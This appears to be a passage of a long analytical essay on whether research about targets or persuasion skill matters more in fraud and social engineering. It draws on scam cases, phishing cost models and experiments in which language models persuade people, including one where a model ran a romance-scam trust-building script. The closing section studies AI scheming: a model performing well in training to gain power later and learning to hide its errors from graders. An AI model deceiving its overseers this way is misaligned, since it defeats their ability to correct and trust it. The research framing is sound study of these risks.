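The attackers who knew the most still needed more persuasion than some who knew less. The criminals who targeted Coinbase had detailed customer files, while the contractor who sought Perkins's phone records reportedly needed only a phone number and four digits. Which facts the attackers had mattered more than how many, because the phone company asked for those four digits.

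The type of request also mattered. Phone companies give customers their records every day, and large companies pay suppliers every day, so the attackers who targeted them were asking for something ordinary. Ferrari's executive and Coinbase's customers would have had to do something rare and risky. The request to Twitter's employees fell in between, because logging in was routine but doing it at a caller's request was less so.

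This makes it hard to tell how far information replaced persuasion in these cases. The easy attacks may have been easy because the attackers had the right facts, because they asked for something ordinary, or both. Rimasauskas could make an ordinary request only because he knew about a real debt, so research may help attackers find requests that need little persuasion.

The cases can't test the strong form of the practitioners' claim, because none compares a well-informed attacker of ordinary skill with a skilled attacker who knows little. The investigator who got past Yuzuk's password is the closest example of an attacker succeeding without a required fact, but he probably had most of the others.

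### Why published cases can make research look too important

The attackers researched their targets in all five cases, but this is weak evidence that research causes success. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each make one attempt, that 800 of them research their targets, and that research makes no difference. If 5% of each group succeed, 40 of the 50 successful attacks will have involved research. Someone who read only the case files would find research in 80% of the successes and might conclude that research made the attacks succeed. They would see the mistake only if they also knew about the 760 researched attacks that failed.

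Publicity can make the bias worse. Prosecutors and journalists probably focus more on large losses, and criminals probably do more research when there is more to steal. If half of the researched successes in this example became public but only a tenth of the others did, 20 of the 21 public cases would involve research.

Failed attacks seldom leave a public record, because an employee who ignores a strange message has no reason to tell a reporter. The attempt on Ferrari is an exception, perhaps partly because it makes a good story. If the caller had known the title of the book and failed because the executive didn't trust his voice, the case would have been better evidence that information isn't enough, but fewer people might have heard of it because the story would have been less interesting.

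Some successful attacks also stay hidden, and these may be the ones that relied most on information. Yuzuk discovered the theft of his records only because a Cingular employee happened to suggest that he look at his bill online. The attackers had deceived the phone company, not him, so he had no suspicious call to remember. The public record may therefore omit many cases in which attackers needed little more than a correct number, which would make target research look less important than it is.

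Investigators can also document information more easily than persuasion. Company registrations, bank transfers and lists of stolen data can survive for years, but usually the only record of a caller's tone of voice is somebody's memory. Prosecutors and companies have legal reasons to focus on information too. The charge against ARG's owner and his son concerned the false use of Social Security numbers, so prosecutors had to establish what the contractors gave the phone companies, not how convincing they sounded. A company that reports a data breach has to explain which data the criminals took, and it may never hear the calls in which they used it.

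Accounts that blame persuasion can also be unreliable. Cingular's story about a sympathetic employee was only what the company believed had happened, and the company had earlier suggested that Yuzuk himself was to blame. A company may prefer to say that a clever caller fooled one employee rather than admit that its checks were weak.

Case histories are more useful for judging whether an attack could have gone ahead without a particular fact. The web form that gave access to Perkins's records reportedly required his digits, and Rimasauskas had to know of a supplier before he could redirect payments meant for it. It's less certain that the Twitter hackers needed the job titles, because the VPN story might have been enough. Attackers don't even need a fact that normally serves as proof if nobody asks for it, which the cleaning-products company Clorox alleges happened when a caller phoned its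 help desk.

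## When do attackers succeed without researching the target?

Attackers can succeed without researching anyone in advance, and some of the most lucrative frauds seem to work this way. Occasionally they succeed because nobody checks who they are. More often, they contact so many people that it makes sense to research only the few who reply.

### A help desk that allegedly skipped the identity check

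Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk from 2013 until a cyberattack in August 2023. Criminals phoned the help desk on August 11, according to court documents described by The Record. Anderson (2025) reports in *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its "service desk" vendor for simply giving out passwords* that the caller posed as an employee and got a new password. The caller also got the agent to reset the account's multi-factor authentication, the extra login step meant to stop someone who has only the password.

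Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the simple rules Clorox says it had given the agents for such calls. Agents had to send anyone who wanted a new password to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the employee's MyID user name and their manager's name. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that Clorox included three partial call transcripts in its lawsuit. In one, the caller complains of having no password and the agent immediately offers to provide one.

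Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed. It also called Clorox's cybersecurity "inept", CPO Magazine reports. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million lawsuit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling doesn't establish that the remaining claims are true.

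If Clorox's account is right, the caller didn't have to prove anything, but they must still have known which number to call and probably whom to impersonate. They may also have had the manager's name ready in case the agent asked. The transcripts can show what the agents asked for, but we can't tell from them what else the caller could have supplied.

The attackers also did some research after they had logged in. Anderson explains that they looked for a more trusted user, found one in IT security, and phoned the help desk again, posing as that person. They could do this research easily and accurately because they were already inside the network.

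The case isn't evidence that skill matters more than research either, since the caller apparently had to do little more than ask. It suggests that both matter less when the target skips a check. An attacker usually can't tell in advance which organisations will skip one, but can find out by phoning several.

### Scams in which the victims select themselves

An attacker who just wants money can succeed without researching a particular target because anyone's money will do, whereas one who wants access to a specific company has to get past that company's staff.

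In the Nigerian scam, someone posing as an attorney emails the target asking for help to move a fortune out of the country, and promises a generous share. The victim sends money in advance to make the transfer possible (Cognition and Culture, *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*). *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, even though the story is so well known that it seems a poor choice.

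Herley argues that an implausible story helps an email scammer. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. The scammer therefore loses time on people who reply, believe the story for a while, and then back out. A ridiculous email keeps most of these people from replying.

He makes the argument precise with a simple model. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the people the scammer corresponds with will eventually pay. Each of these brings a net profit of *G*, and each of the others wastes effort worth *C*. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if

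*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

For example, if 1% of the people an attacker corresponds with will pay, the attacker makes money only if the profit from each of them is more than 99 times the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay.

In this invented example, a scammer can send either of two emails to the same million people. Each victim brings a net profit of $1,000, and the last two rows show the overall profit or loss for two different costs of a wasted correspondence.

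| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| **People who reply** | 10,000 | 300 |
| **People who eventually pay** | 80 | 40 |
| **Share of repliers who pay** | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| **Result if a wasted correspondence costs $20** | $118,400 loss | $34,800 profit |
| **Result if it costs $1** | $70,080 profit | $39,740 profit |

At $20, the scam breaks even only if at least 2% of the people who reply end up paying. The plausible email brings in twice as many victims but loses money because it also draws replies from thousands of people who won't pay.

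In principle, the scammer could get the same result through research, by writing only to people who are likely to pay. In Herley's model, the attacker can score each person on anything observable, such as where they live, where they work and which accounts they have. But the scammer mainly wants to know who is gullible, and people don't publish that. To learn which observable facts predict it, the scammer might need to study hundreds of past victims, and Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000, or even fewer, would fall for the scam. The email avoids this problem because anyone who answers it has shown that they find the story believable.

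Herley also shows why a scammer who guesses badly can soon run out of money. If each attempt costs $20 and one target in 1,000 will pay, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a victim.

Herley tests this argument only against the wording of the emails. He has no data on how many people reply to plausible and implausible versions or how much they pay. Scammers may name Nigeria simply because they copy old emails that once worked. The website's catalogue of scams may also exaggerate the pattern, since people are more likely to submit emails they immediately recognize as scams.

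Even if Herley is right, self-selection reduces the need for research more than the need for persuasion. He notes that the scam takes skill in manipulation, because the scammer still has to talk the victim into paying. But the people who remain should be unusually easy to persuade, so the scammer may need less skill than with an average person.

The strategy also depends on conversations being expensive. In the invented example, the plausible email is more profitable when a wasted correspondence costs less than about $4. Scammers who can use a language model for the correspondence might therefore start sending more plausible emails, still without researching anyone.

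### Learning about the victim during the conversation

Romance and investment scammers also begin with very little information about their targets, but they soon learn more. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, describing a fraud called romance-baiting. The scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in the criminal organisations behind these scams, mostly in Southeast Asia. Most of the 145 were low-level scammers, and many of those had been victims of human trafficking.

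The scammers start with a "wrong number" text or a message on social media or a dating site. They can learn a little about the target from a dating profile, but they mainly rely on asking. One trafficking victim said that workers had to collect "key information" in the first few conversations: name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts.

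The workers then spend weeks or months building trust, using what they have learned to mirror the target's interests and values. Once the target trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague who specialises in getting the money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a similar final stage. Victims see fake profits on a fake platform, and when they try to withdraw their money, the scammers demand taxes and fees.

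These scammers do hardly any research in advance because they learn about the victim after making contact. Their success is evidence that advance research isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that information is unimportant. By the time they ask for money, they may know the victim better than any phishing attacker in the field experiments did.

Getting facts from the victim has some advantages over looking them up. The victim usually knows the right answers, whereas Heiding and colleagues' search tool sometimes described the wrong person. Victims also won't find it suspicious that a friend remembers what they said last week. Waiting for a reply before researching someone is also cheaper. If researching one person takes $3.50 worth of time and one in 100 people replies, researching everyone first costs $350 per reply, compared with $3.50 for researching only those who reply.

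Scammers can also choose a persona without researching individual targets. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The managers had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and it made the character look too well off to be after their money.

### Language models and humans as romance scammers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the trust-building part of this work. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they said was a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

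The human partners had six hours of training. Both they and the program used similar invented personalities and followed similar plans for the week, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks. The program kept the latest messages and summaries of earlier chats, so it seems to have learned about the volunteers mainly by talking to them. It also made deliberate typing mistakes and waited before replying, to seem more human.

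On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the 22 volunteers (about 10), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about 4). Volunteers also rated the program higher on trust questionnaires (*p* = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would seldom arise by chance).

The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. Every volunteer received both requests, so the test depends on how many people agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the program's, then six people agreed only to the program's request and none agreed only to the human's, which gives a *p*-value of 0.03. If one of the four refused the program, the *p*-value would be 0.07, which is weak evidence from such a small study.

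The requests were also for different apps. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the program recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and that those held in forced labour are desperate to succeed.

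Still, the experiment is some evidence that attackers who start with equally little information can get quite different results. The volunteers described the program as a good listener and sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, which gave it more chances to learn about them. In a long conversation, skill at getting people to talk also produces information, so it is hard to tell whether the skill or the information led to the result.

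The program could also recover from mistakes. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and the volunteers accepted excuses such as having a forgetful day. An attacker who can hold a conversation therefore needs accurate facts less than the sender of a phishing email, who gets no chance to explain a wrong detail.

### When research pays for itself

Whether attackers do research also depends on what it costs. For a given target, research is worthwhile when

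Δ*p* × *V* > *c*,

where Δ*p* is the amount by which research raises the chance of success, *V* is the value of a success, and *c* is the cost of the research. Dividing the cost by the added chance gives the break-even value, which is how much a success has to be worth before research pays.

In the Braunschweig experiment, Czybik and colleagues spent about $20 on web searches and estimate that running the language models would have cost $100 in rented computing time. The total of $120 for 4,010 emails is $0.03 each. These emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.9% for the two generic emails combined. At 6.1 percentage points more clicks, an attacker would break even if each click were worth about $0.49 ($0.03 / 0.061).

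The human expert needed seven minutes per person, which costs $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The expert's emails raised the click rate by 20.3 percentage points, so they break even if each additional click is worth about $17.

These figures make research look slightly more effective than it is, because the people they compare aren't similar. The table repeats the calculation for comparable people, whose rates were 5.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for automated spear phishing.

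| Change in method | Added cost per email | Break-even value of a click, as reported | Break-even value of a click, comparable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generic to automated spear phishing** | $0.03 | $0.49 | $0.66 |
| **Generic to human spear phishing** | $3.50 | $17 | $19 |
| **Automated to human spear phishing** | $3.47 | $24 | $25 |

The last row matters most to an attacker who has access to a language model. Such an attacker earns the most by using the model when a click is worth between $0.66 and $25, and by paying a human when it is worth more. The value of a click depends on how often clicks lead to theft and how much is stolen. If one click in 500 led to a theft of $10,000, a click would be worth $20. Paying a human would then earn the attacker more than sending generic emails, but less than using the model.

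The costs exclude the work of building the system, and the break-even values are as uncertain as the click rates used to calculate them. The break-even value also varies with the target. For people with long public profiles, the automated emails added less than one percentage point to the click rate, so a click would have to be worth about $3.45 to break even. That estimate is very rough because only 10 of these people clicked on the generic emails.

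Facts about a workplace can be even cheaper to gather. At the same wage, an hour spent learning the procedures of a company with 1,000 employees costs three cents per employee.

### Why scammers may prefer more targets to better research

Criminals still send generic messages, even if almost any click is worth more than $0.66. The break-even calculation assumes a fixed list of targets, such as the staff of one university. A scammer who can write to anyone can also get more clicks by writing to more people.

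Automated research multiplied the click rate among comparable people by about 1.8, so it lowers this scammer's cost per click only if it multiplies the cost of each email by less than that. If finding and emailing another person costs one cent, adding three cents of research makes each email four times as expensive, and the scammer gets more clicks for the same money by sending more generic emails. At that price, research becomes the better choice when reaching another person costs more than about four cents. The human expert's emails multiplied the click rate by 4.1, but the expert's research is the better choice only when reaching another person costs more than about $1.10.

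Research is most valuable when suitable targets are scarce. Someone who wants to break into a particular company is limited to its employees, but a romance scammer can move on to the next phone number. Attackers who can switch targets this easily may make a great deal of money even though almost all their attempts fail. The practitioners' claim is more plausible for attackers who need to deceive a particular person.

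### Do criminals pay for data or for conversation?

Criminals' spending might show whether they value target research or persuasion skill more. The best recent evidence that they pay for data is the bribery of Coinbase's support agents, which the company disclosed in 2025.

The romance-baiting organisations spend most of their effort on conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted targets and built trust with them. The other 13% handled everything else, including management, money laundering, technical work and the final extraction of money. The organisations buy identities for $70 to $100 each, but they use them to register social media accounts, not to learn about victims. An insider said that a copy of a fake investment website costs a little over $200. Both purchases support the scammer's invented identity and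 story.

This looks like evidence that conversation is worth more than data, but forced labour makes it hard to interpret. A business that pays its workers little or nothing may use a lot of labour even if each worker adds little. The scripts and training also let people start without experience, so the organisations aren't paying for rare talent in most of these jobs. But insiders consistently said that the organisations reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

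Fluent conversation is also getting easier to produce. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their tone, to write in languages they didn't speak, and to draft replies from the victim's earlier messages. None reported a scam that a language model ran from start to finish. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to the models.

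The FBI's figures for 2025 include 22,364 complaints with some connection to AI and losses of $893 million from them. The figures don't show how much the AI contributed, and a victim who never noticed that a message came from a language model wouldn't have mentioned AI.

Public information also seems to be cheap, since the searches in the Braunschweig experiment cost about half a cent per person. To get private information, such as a bank's customer records, somebody has to steal it or bribe an employee. If both fluent writing and public facts cost next to nothing, private data may become the main difference between attackers. But the evidence on spending comes from crimes with different needs, so it can't show whether a criminal would pay for data or persuasion when either would work. A better test would compare what the same group pays for a file on each victim with what it pays for a more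 persuasive caller.

### Reported losses by type of fraud

The latest FBI figures show how much money criminals can make without prior research. The FBI released them on April 6, 2026, according to Alston & Bird. They cover 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. The averages in this table are losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
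|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| **Business email compromise** | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| **Fake technical or customer support** | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| **Confidence and romance fraud** | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| **Government impersonation** | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| **Phishing and spoofing** | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

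Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud alone. The FBI says that these scammers typically reach people through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, much as Gressel and colleagues describe. Business email compromise, in which criminals use email to impersonate someone such as a supplier or an executive and redirect a payment, usually requires more knowledge in advance. Rimasauskas, for instance, had to know which supplier Google and Facebook paid. Victims reported losing less than half as much to business email compromise as to cryptocurrency investment fraud.

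That comparison doesn't show that scammers succeed more often when they skip the research. Total losses equal the number of attempts times the success rate times the average loss, and the FBI counts complaints, not attempts. The 24,768 complaints about business email compromise would imply a success rate of about 10% if there were 250,000 attempts, but only 0.1% or so if there were 25 million. Investment scammers could succeed far less often and still take more money by contacting far more people.

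The average losses are also a poor measure of how well each method works. Romance-baiting victims may pay many times over several months, while a company may discover a redirected payment when the real supplier asks for its money. Phishing accounts for only about 1% of reported losses partly because it is often the first step in another crime, which the victim may report under a different category.

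CyberScoop points out that many victims never report the crime, and they may be more willing to report some kinds than others. Someone who lost their savings in a romance scam may be too ashamed to tell anyone, whereas a company may have to report a loss to its insurer. The FBI also categorizes crimes by how the criminal took the money, not by what the criminal knew about the victim. Some investment scammers may have bought lists of promising targets, and some business email compromise may begin with a generic email that happens to reach the right clerk.

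## Does personal information make an argument more persuasive?

In the largest experiments on political persuasion, personal information made arguments only slightly more persuasive. In phishing experiments, a well-chosen fact about the target has sometimes quadrupled the success rate. The difference may come from how the persuader uses the information.

An attacker can use a fact to support a false identity or story, as the thief at the water company does with the engineer's trip. A persuader can also use a fact to tailor an argument to the listener, which researchers call personalisation or, in politics, microtargeting. A pension adviser who knows that the company's payroll clerk is 58 would talk to the clerk about retirement income rather than house deposits, and could do this without a false identity. The phishing experiments mostly concern the first use. Testing the second requires a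 persuader who doesn't pretend to be anyone the listener knows.

### The largest test of personalised argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Language models tried to persuade each participant to adopt a position on one of 707 political issues, in text conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points.

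The researchers gave some of the models information about the participant. In the simplest version, this was the participant's first rating and their written reason for it. In others, the researchers trained the model, or a second model that chose between its possible replies, on conversations that came with nine further facts, such as the participant's age, education and political party.

Across all these methods, personal information added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Most of the other changes that the researchers tested added more:

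| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| **A conversation instead of one written message (GPT-4.5)** | 3.60 |
| **A newer version of GPT-4o with different final training** | 3.50 |
| **A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models)** | 2.32 |
| **An instruction to use facts and evidence** | 2.29 |
| **Ten times the computing power in training** | 1.59 |
| **A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models)** | 0.63 |
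| **Personal information** | 0.43 |

Personal information increases the average effect by less than a twentieth, or a ratio of about 1.05. The ratio for automated research at Braunschweig was about 1.8, but it is based on how many people clicked, while the 1.05 is based on how far opinions moved.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different persuasion strategies, two of which fitted the argument to the listener. One told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

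Every model could read what the participant wrote during the conversation, so the experiments measured only the benefit of having personal information in advance. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that knowing about the person is useless. Romance scammers can also learn about their targets by asking them, so they do little research beforehand.

### A debate experiment and its correction

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 US adults hold ten-minute online debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

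The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the opponent's side afterwards. The baseline is an ordinary debate between two people, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Opponent | Without personal information | With personal information |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Baseline | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| **GPT-4** | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

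Only GPT-4 with personal information clearly beat the human baseline, but this does not show that the information made the difference. That would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, suggests that personalisation was "crucial", based on the same pattern in an early version of the results.

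The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained that this result came from a calculation error. Personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (*P* = 0.07). The researchers now say the comparison alone can't establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

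The corrected result isn't evidence that personalisation fails, either. A 48.7% increase in the odds would mean that the version of GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive in about 60% of the cases where the two versions differed, with an interval of 49% to 69%. The experiment had only 150 debates per condition, too few to distinguish a large benefit from the tiny one that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

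Personal information didn't noticeably help the human debaters. They had no extra time to read it and plan how to use it, so this may be weak evidence about persuaders who prepare properly. Salvi and colleagues also found no measurable difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without the information. They suspect that any benefit came from GPT-4's choice of points.

Experiments with written messages have given mixed results too. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) summarise three in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. In one, demographic and political data made no significant difference to GPT-4's persuasiveness. In another, ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than its general ones. In the third, political adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit readers' personalities did slightly better than generic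 adverts.

### Matching a message to its hearer's motives

Psychologists studied personalised messages long before language models could write them. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 702 experiments, which had 206,482 participants in total. The experiments tested messages that appealed to what the recipient cared about, such as their goals or values. For example, a charity might stress to volunteers who want to meet people that they can network, and to altruistic volunteers that their work benefits society.

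Matching increased persuasion by an average of *r* = 0.20 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.22). If the compared groups were equal in size and their scores roughly followed a bell curve, a person who got the matched message would be more persuaded than one who got the other message about 61% of the time. Other kinds of matching, including to age and similar characteristics, usually average less than *r* = 0.10, which corresponds to at most 56%. The personal information in the debate experiment was mostly of this weaker kind.

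The average of 0.20 probably overstates what a persuader gains by researching someone. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects when the comparison message conflicted with the hearer's motives. Suppose a neutral message persuades 30% of people, a matched one 33%, and a conflicting one 24%. An experiment comparing the matched and conflicting messages would show a gain of nine percentage points, but a persuader who would otherwise have sent the neutral message gains only three. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, note that studies often fail to separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching. This may help explain why Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared personalised AI with ordinary AI, found so little benefit from personalisation.

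The effects were also larger when researchers created the motive themselves than when they measured one that people already had. A persuader who researches a target can only discover existing motives. Matching a message to people's circumstances worked better than matching it to differences between individuals. Similarly, in phishing, how well a message fits the recipient's context seems to matter more than most facts about the recipient.

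Researchers had earlier disputed the same question in advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues drew on methods for estimating psychological traits from people's digital footprints. After three field experiments with online adverts, they concluded that adverts work better when they match the audience's traits.

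Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the experiments couldn't support this conclusion because they didn't adequately control for other differences related to both the targeting and the results. For example, if an advertising platform shows each advert to the users it expects to click, two adverts will reach different people, and the better-matched one might sell more because of who saw it rather than because of the match. The same kind of problem affected the headline result at Braunschweig.

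### Skill without personal information

If personal information adds so little to an argument, general skill may explain more of the difference between persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers. The debaters spent about eight hours researching the policy issues beforehand, but the article mentions no personal data about the people being persuaded that was available to either the humans or the AI.

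These figures show how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with an AI conversation about a neutral topic:

| Persuader | Points |
|---|---|
| **Randomly chosen members of the public** | 4.7 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 |
| **Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 |
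| **AI systems** | About 13 |

The tournament's best performers beat randomly chosen people by 2.5 points, nearly six times the 0.43 points that personal information added for language models. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, and the tournament performers had more practice and larger financial incentives. But if personal information helps humans as little as it helped the models, a skilled persuader without it would beat an ordinary persuader with it. The strong form of the practitioners' claim, that research matters more than skill, therefore looks false for political arguments between strangers.

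Individuals within each group differed much less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a persuader's true ability typically differed from their group's average by about 0.7 points. Natural talent may therefore account for little of the variation, while selection, preparation and practice may account for more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could provide. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). Across the groups of persuaders and AI systems, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%, so the number of claims may matter more than their accuracy.

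Much of this "skill" is therefore knowledge of the topic. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or asking questions and listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

Shifting someone's opinion by a few points is also very different from getting them to act. In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to a real request, although the stakes were low and the charity was genuine.

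Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts. Someone who impersonates a friend is trying to exploit that trust.

### Why a false identity might benefit more from personal facts

One interpretation of these results is that people judge identities and arguments differently. Someone who gets a message from a supposed colleague can check it against what they already know, so a correct detail helps show that the sender is genuine. Someone who hears an argument for a new tax mostly judges whether it is any good, and the speaker's knowledge of their age or job is no evidence that the tax would work.

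Personal information can still help a persuader choose between arguments, but only if different people respond to different ones. The most it can add is

E[max *v*(*a*, *h*)] − max E[*v*(*a*, *h*)],

where *v*(*a*, *h*) is how far argument *a* moves hearer *h*, E is the average over all hearers, and max picks the best argument. The first term is the result of choosing the best argument for each hearer, and the second is the result of using the best single argument for everyone.

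Suppose that half of the listeners move 10 points in response to an argument about cost and 6 in response to one about fairness, and the other half do the reverse. A persuader who can make only one argument moves people by 8 points on average without personal information and by 10 with it. The information would add nothing if everyone found the cost argument more convincing, or if the persuader had time to make both arguments and each listener responded to the one they found more convincing.

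Personal information may have added so little in long conversations because an AI that could make dozens of claims had less need to choose the right one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may increase the chance that a person encounters the arguments they are most receptive to, though their data can't distinguish this from other explanations. But in the debate experiment, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

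Personal information could also help phishing more than argument because the experiments used different kinds of facts. The phishing experiments with the largest gains used the identities of the target's friends and coworkers, whereas the persuasion experiments used demographics and political opinions. Descriptive facts such as job responsibilities did little for phishing either, so knowing someone's age and education might help an impostor as little as it helps a debater.

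An experiment to separate these explanations would have to use the same facts in both deceptive and honest messages. With an employer's permission, researchers could send staff messages asking them to sign up for a training course. Half the messages would come from an invented colleague, and the other half from an outside organisation that gave its real name and argued for the course on its merits. Within each half, a random selection of messages would mention the recipient's current project and the people working on it.

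If the interpretation is right, these details should help the supposed colleague much more than the outsider. Suppose they raised sign-ups from 10% to 18% for the colleague, but only from 10% to 11% for the outsider. The researchers would need about 2,700 recipients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two increases. If the details helped both senders equally, the kind of fact would explain the results better than the way the persuader uses it.

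## How far does the human evidence apply to an AI that deceives its overseers?

An AI that deceived its overseers would misrepresent its aims and not its identity, so only part of the evidence on human social engineers carries over to it. The case for carrying it over is an argument by analogy:

1. Human deceivers need information about their targets.
2. An AI that deceives its overseers faces a similar task.
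3. So the AI would need information about its overseers.

The first step is too strong, because Nigerian and romance scammers take money from people they haven't researched in advance. But these scammers can move on to somebody else, whereas an AI can't normally choose who trains and tests it. It is more like an attacker who has to get past the staff of one company, and the right facts usually help such an attacker. The first step should therefore be limited to the claim that information about a fixed target tends to raise the success rate. The conclusion then weakens to the claim that information about its overseers would help the AI.

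The second step is harder to assess, because it depends on what the AI would be deceiving people about.

### Deception about aims

Much of the worry about AI deception concerns what *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a campaigning politician who claims to care deeply about a voter's pet issue. The voter knows who the politician is and is wrong only about the motive.

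Carlsmith puts the probability of this outcome at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation. The estimate is his own judgement, based on theoretical arguments, and he thinks the question is ultimately empirical.

Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming. The AI must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it. It must also expect that doing well in training will bring it more power later. Only the first requirement is about information, which Carlsmith divides into two kinds. General information includes how machine learning works. "Self-locating" information covers which lab is training the model, when, and on what reward signal. He doubts a model needs much self-locating information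 to start scheming, since it could decide that the best plan is to perform well now and learn more later, whoever is training it.

These facts are all about an organisation's procedures or the world in general, not about an individual overseer. The thief at the water company had to find out who ran the payroll before starting, but a schemer could start by doing good work for people it knew nothing about.

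An AI can also deceive people without any long-term plan. Carlsmith expects careless human feedback to reward AIs for seeming better behaved than they are. If the people who grade a model's answers prefer a confident answer to an admission of error, for example, training will push the model towards hiding its errors. A con artist has to research what the targets like to hear, but the model learns this from thousands of grades, and it mostly learns what the graders like as a group.

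### Overseers already know who the AI is

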